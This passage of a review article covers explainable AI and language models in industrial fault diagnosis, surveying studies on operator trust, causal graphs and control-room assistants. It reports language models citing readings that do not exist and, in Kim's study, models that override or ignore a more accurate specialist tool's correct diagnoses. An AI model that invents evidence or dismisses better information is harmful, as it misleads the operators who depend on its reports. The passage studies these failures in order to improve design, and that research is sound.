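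This works only if the arrows stand for physical effects. Li and Groth compare several kinds of graph used in diagnosis programs, and many of them aren't causal. The table shows five of these kinds of graph applied to the tank.

| Kind of graph | What a link might mean for the tank | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Valve command and inlet flow tend to rise together | The association may be a coincidence |
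| Topology | A pipe joins the valve to the tank | Being connected doesn't guarantee an effect |
| Fault path | A blockage lowers the flow, then the level | It leaves out faults that nobody foresaw |
| Functional | The valve supplies liquid to maintain the level | An expert has to write it, and may be wrong |
| Temporal causal | Changes in valve command come before changes in flow | It depends on assumptions and good data |

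Control loops make it harder to learn causal links from data. For example, if a controller holds a tank's level near 60 per cent, the records may show hardly any relation between inlet flow and level, even though the flow affects the level.

A program can also use a graph without tracing causes through it as an engineer would. Graph neural networks pass information between linked points, but learn from data how to combine it. Li and Groth warn that weak or spurious links in these networks can amplify misleading patterns, and that a program may display a clear path through the graph that had little to do with its calculation.

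They also describe work that uses a functional model of the plant to filter explanations, so that operators see only causes consistent with the physical process. This should make the display easier to follow, but the filter could remove the entry, such as the temperature of the liquid, that would have warned the operator about a bad diagnosis. Flagging the inconsistent entry would be safer than hiding it.

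Li and Groth argue for research on causal graphs but report no experiment. They review a nuclear diagnosis method that combines expert knowledge with data. It did well in simulations but had limits in locating a fault's root cause and path. Their engineering case is persuasive, but they don't show that operators catch more wrong diagnoses when they see a causal path.

### Language models that explain a diagnosis

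A language model can turn readings into a paragraph that sounds as if an experienced colleague wrote it. The operator has to check whether the readings it cites are real, and whether they support the named fault more than other possible faults. The table shows three sentences a language model might write to support a diagnosis of a blocked inlet valve in the leaking tank.

| Sentence in the explanation | Are the readings real? | Do they favour a blocked valve over a leak? |
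|---|---|---|
| The valve command is high and the level is steady | Yes | No, a leak causes both |
| The inlet flow is only 10 although the valve command is 60 per cent | No, the meter reads 12 | They would if they were real |
| The inlet flow exceeds the outlet flow, which is typical of a blocked valve | Yes | No, they favour a leak |

Ordinary software can compare each cited number with the plant's data and mark any that don't match. It would catch the second sentence but pass the other two. Catching those requires knowing what each fault does to the tank. Operators also have to notice what the explanation leaves out, so it helps to decide, before reading it, which measurement would distinguish the likely faults.

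Some systems use a language model only to explain a diagnosis that another tool has made. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) of Argonne National Laboratory use one to explain faults found by PRO-AID, a diagnostic tool that compares plant data with physical models of the components. A mistake in the explanation doesn't change the diagnosis, but it could still lead an operator to reject a correct one.

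In other designs, the language model decides when to run the diagnostic tools and answers operators' questions about the results. Liang and Sin (2026), in *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, tested this with several language models. Performance varied a lot, and it depended more on how reliably a model used the tools and how well it reasoned about uncertainty than on its size. They used another language model to judge the quality of the reports written for operators. This is quick and cheap, but a report that a language model rates highly may still mislead an operator.

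Language models can also help with checking. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) reports a case study in which a language model flagged inconsistent readings, such as negative flow rates, on a small reactor testbed. *Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (2025) describes a system that tests a language model's proposed response on a simulated copy of the plant. After a few rounds of correction, the system found effective actions for a clogged pipe. A simulation is a much better test of a response than the fluency of the text, but it can mislead if it models the wrong fault. If the simulated tank has a blocked valve and the real one has a leak, opening the bypass will appear to work even though it doesn't address the leak.

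### When a language model overrules a better diagnosis

A plant that already has a reliable diagnostic program might add a language model to combine the program's output with other information. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested whether this improves the diagnosis. Seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, first diagnosed 150 Tennessee Eastman runs from a summary of the readings, choosing from six possible answers that included normal running. They then received the same summary along with the diagnosis of a specialist program, a simple statistical model fitted to earlier runs.

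| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language model, from the readings alone | 64.7% |
| Language model that also saw the specialist's diagnosis | 77.4% |
| The same, with an instruction to weigh the two sources | 76.1% |
| The same, with the instruction and the model's own earlier diagnosis | 72.2% |
| Specialist program alone | 83.3% |

The specialist's diagnosis helped the language models, but the plant would have done better using the specialist alone. Most of the loss came from the language models failing to adopt the specialist's correct diagnoses. In 295 cases the specialist was right and the language model was initially wrong, and the language model stayed wrong in 140 of them. In another 99 cases the language model was initially right and the specialist was wrong, and the language model switched to a wrong answer in only 15. When the language models were also shown their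 own earlier diagnosis, they never abandoned a correct answer, but they stayed wrong in 215 of the 295 cases where the specialist was right.

The models differed widely. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97 per cent of the specialist's corrections but kept only a quarter of its own correct answers when the specialist was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all of its correct answers but accepted none of the corrections. A plant that changes its language model could therefore see different errors even with the same specialist program. More reasoning effort didn't clearly solve the problem. In four of the models, it raised accuracy by 5.2 points when they had only the readings, but by just 2.2 points when they also had the specialist's diagnosis, and the smaller gain could be chance.

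Better evidence did help in one setting. Kim gave the models a wrong diagnosis with vibration data from machine bearings. One version of the data included the frequencies at which each kind of bearing fault should show up. On cases the models could diagnose with either version, they abandoned a correct answer about 25 percentage points less often when they had those frequencies. The improvement makes sense because the frequencies are discriminating symptoms. Merely grouping the chemical plant's readings by subsystem made no clear difference.

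Kim's counts also suggest that a display could make better use of the two sources by showing both diagnoses and treating disagreement as a reason to check. Before the language models were given the specialist's diagnosis, both sources were right in 580 of the 1,050 cases and both were wrong in 76. Even if they gave the same wrong answer in all 76, their shared diagnoses were right 88 per cent of the time. When their diagnoses differed, the specialist was right between 63 and 75 per cent of the time. This works only if the language model gives its diagnosis before it receives the specialist's, since otherwise it may copy the specialist's answer.

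Kim chose a specialist program that made enough mistakes for the sources to correct each other, so a different program could give different figures. The experiment also measures how language models respond to advice, not how operators do.

A list of candidates may be more dependable than a single answer. In *A Simulation Platform for AUV Fault Recovery* (2026), language models were asked to diagnose a shift in the centre of gravity of a simulated underwater vehicle. GPT-5.5 included the true cause among its top three candidates in 85 to 90 per cent of trials, but ranked it first in only 43 to 75 per cent, depending on the prompt. Smaller models that can run on local computers did worse, and one ranked the true cause first in at most 5 per cent of trials. Plants that don't want to send their data outside may have to rely on such models. The study tested only one kind of fault, and again no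 people took part.

### Tests with people

Operators can err by accepting a wrong diagnosis or by rejecting a right one. Researchers can measure both errors by recording a person's own diagnosis, showing them the aid's, and then recording their final decision. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of operators who monitor drones for cyberattacks, describes this method. Its two measures are how often people correct themselves when the AI is right and how often they keep a correct judgement when the AI is wrong. Kim used the same measures for language models. Such published counts are hard to find for plant operators who use learned models or language models.

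In *A Systems Approach to Redesigning Human-AI Interactions in Gaslift Operations*, Momoh (2025) asked 131 people at five levels of expertise to read a language model's answers to a troubleshooting problem in gas lift, where operators inject gas into an oil well to help the oil rise. Each person saw one of four prepared versions, which differed in tone, confidence and accuracy, and rated their trust after each of five steps. Apart from accuracy, people trusted answers more if they were clear, cited sources and gave a confidence score. Experts paid more attention to technical validity, while less experienced people paid more attention to clarity and whether there was enough information.

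A language model can easily give a clear answer with citations and a confidence score when its diagnosis is wrong, and the citations help only if someone opens them. Momoh measured how much people trusted the answers, so the study doesn't show whether these features would have led them to act on a wrong answer.

In Dutta and colleagues' experiment with simulated spacecraft faults, explanations also raised situation awareness, but the agent's accuracy did not significantly affect it. People who feel better informed may therefore be no better at noticing that the agent is often wrong.

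It may be more useful to tell people where the aid is weak. *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (Rieger, Schindler and colleagues, 2025) compared people who knew about a specific weakness of an AI system with people who had the same system without that information and people who had no support. As the title states, explaining the weakness improved joint performance. In the tank example, operators could be told that the program was never trained on data from a leak. Unlike a general warning that the program can make mistakes, this would tell them which fault to rule out.

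Nuclear researchers have involved plant staff mainly to improve their tools. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* describes VIPER, a maintenance display that lets users ask about a diagnosis, its confidence level and the data behind it. Its developers held user studies with experts from the American utility PSEG and other nuclear organisations to build trust. This is different from testing whether users would reject a wrong diagnosis, because an aid could gain users' trust without helping them reject its errors.

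Studies in other fields give conflicting hints about what operators would do. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays with AI advice. Explanations in words led to overreliance, but explanations that combined words with a map of the important image regions were the most useful. Explanations did harm when their quality didn't match that of the advice, for example when correct advice came with an explanation that contained many errors. This is a reason for plants to check the readings a language model cites, even if its diagnoses are usually right. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports a similar problem in neuroradiology, where people took GPT-4's fluent reasons as a sign of competence and deferred to wrong recommendations. It suggests requiring users to answer a question, such as why the recommendation might be wrong, before they can accept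 it.

*Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports the most favourable result. In a manufacturing task, people given AI with explanations had a median error rate about one fifth that of people given AI without them. Explanations may help more in work like quality inspection, where a person can see the product directly, than they help the tank operator, who has to infer a leak from meters.

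### Assistants in working control rooms

Plants have started to use these systems before such questions have answers. Honeywell launched an AI assistant for control rooms in March 2026, after pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) describes the TotalEnergies pilot at Port Arthur, Texas, on a unit that breaks down the heaviest part of crude oil. Payne's *Honeywell launches AI control room assistant* (2026) reports the company's claim that the system predicted alarm incidents an average of five to ten minutes before they occurred. To judge how much to rely on the system, operators would also need to know how many predicted alarms never occurred and how many real ones it missed.

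In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, Brian Ashcraft, an engineer at Dow, says that operators and engineers abandon AI advisers that can't explain their conclusions. He says an operator who can't explain the advice is "obligated to turn it off". This protects the plant from unexplained bad advice, but the plant also loses unexplained good advice. A fluent language model can give an explanation for either kind, so a missing explanation no longer keeps operators from following it.

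Predictions are also harder to check than diagnoses, because the symptoms may not have appeared yet. Operators can find out whether a prediction was right by waiting ten minutes, but if they act at once and no alarm sounds, they can't tell whether their action prevented the alarm or the prediction was wrong.
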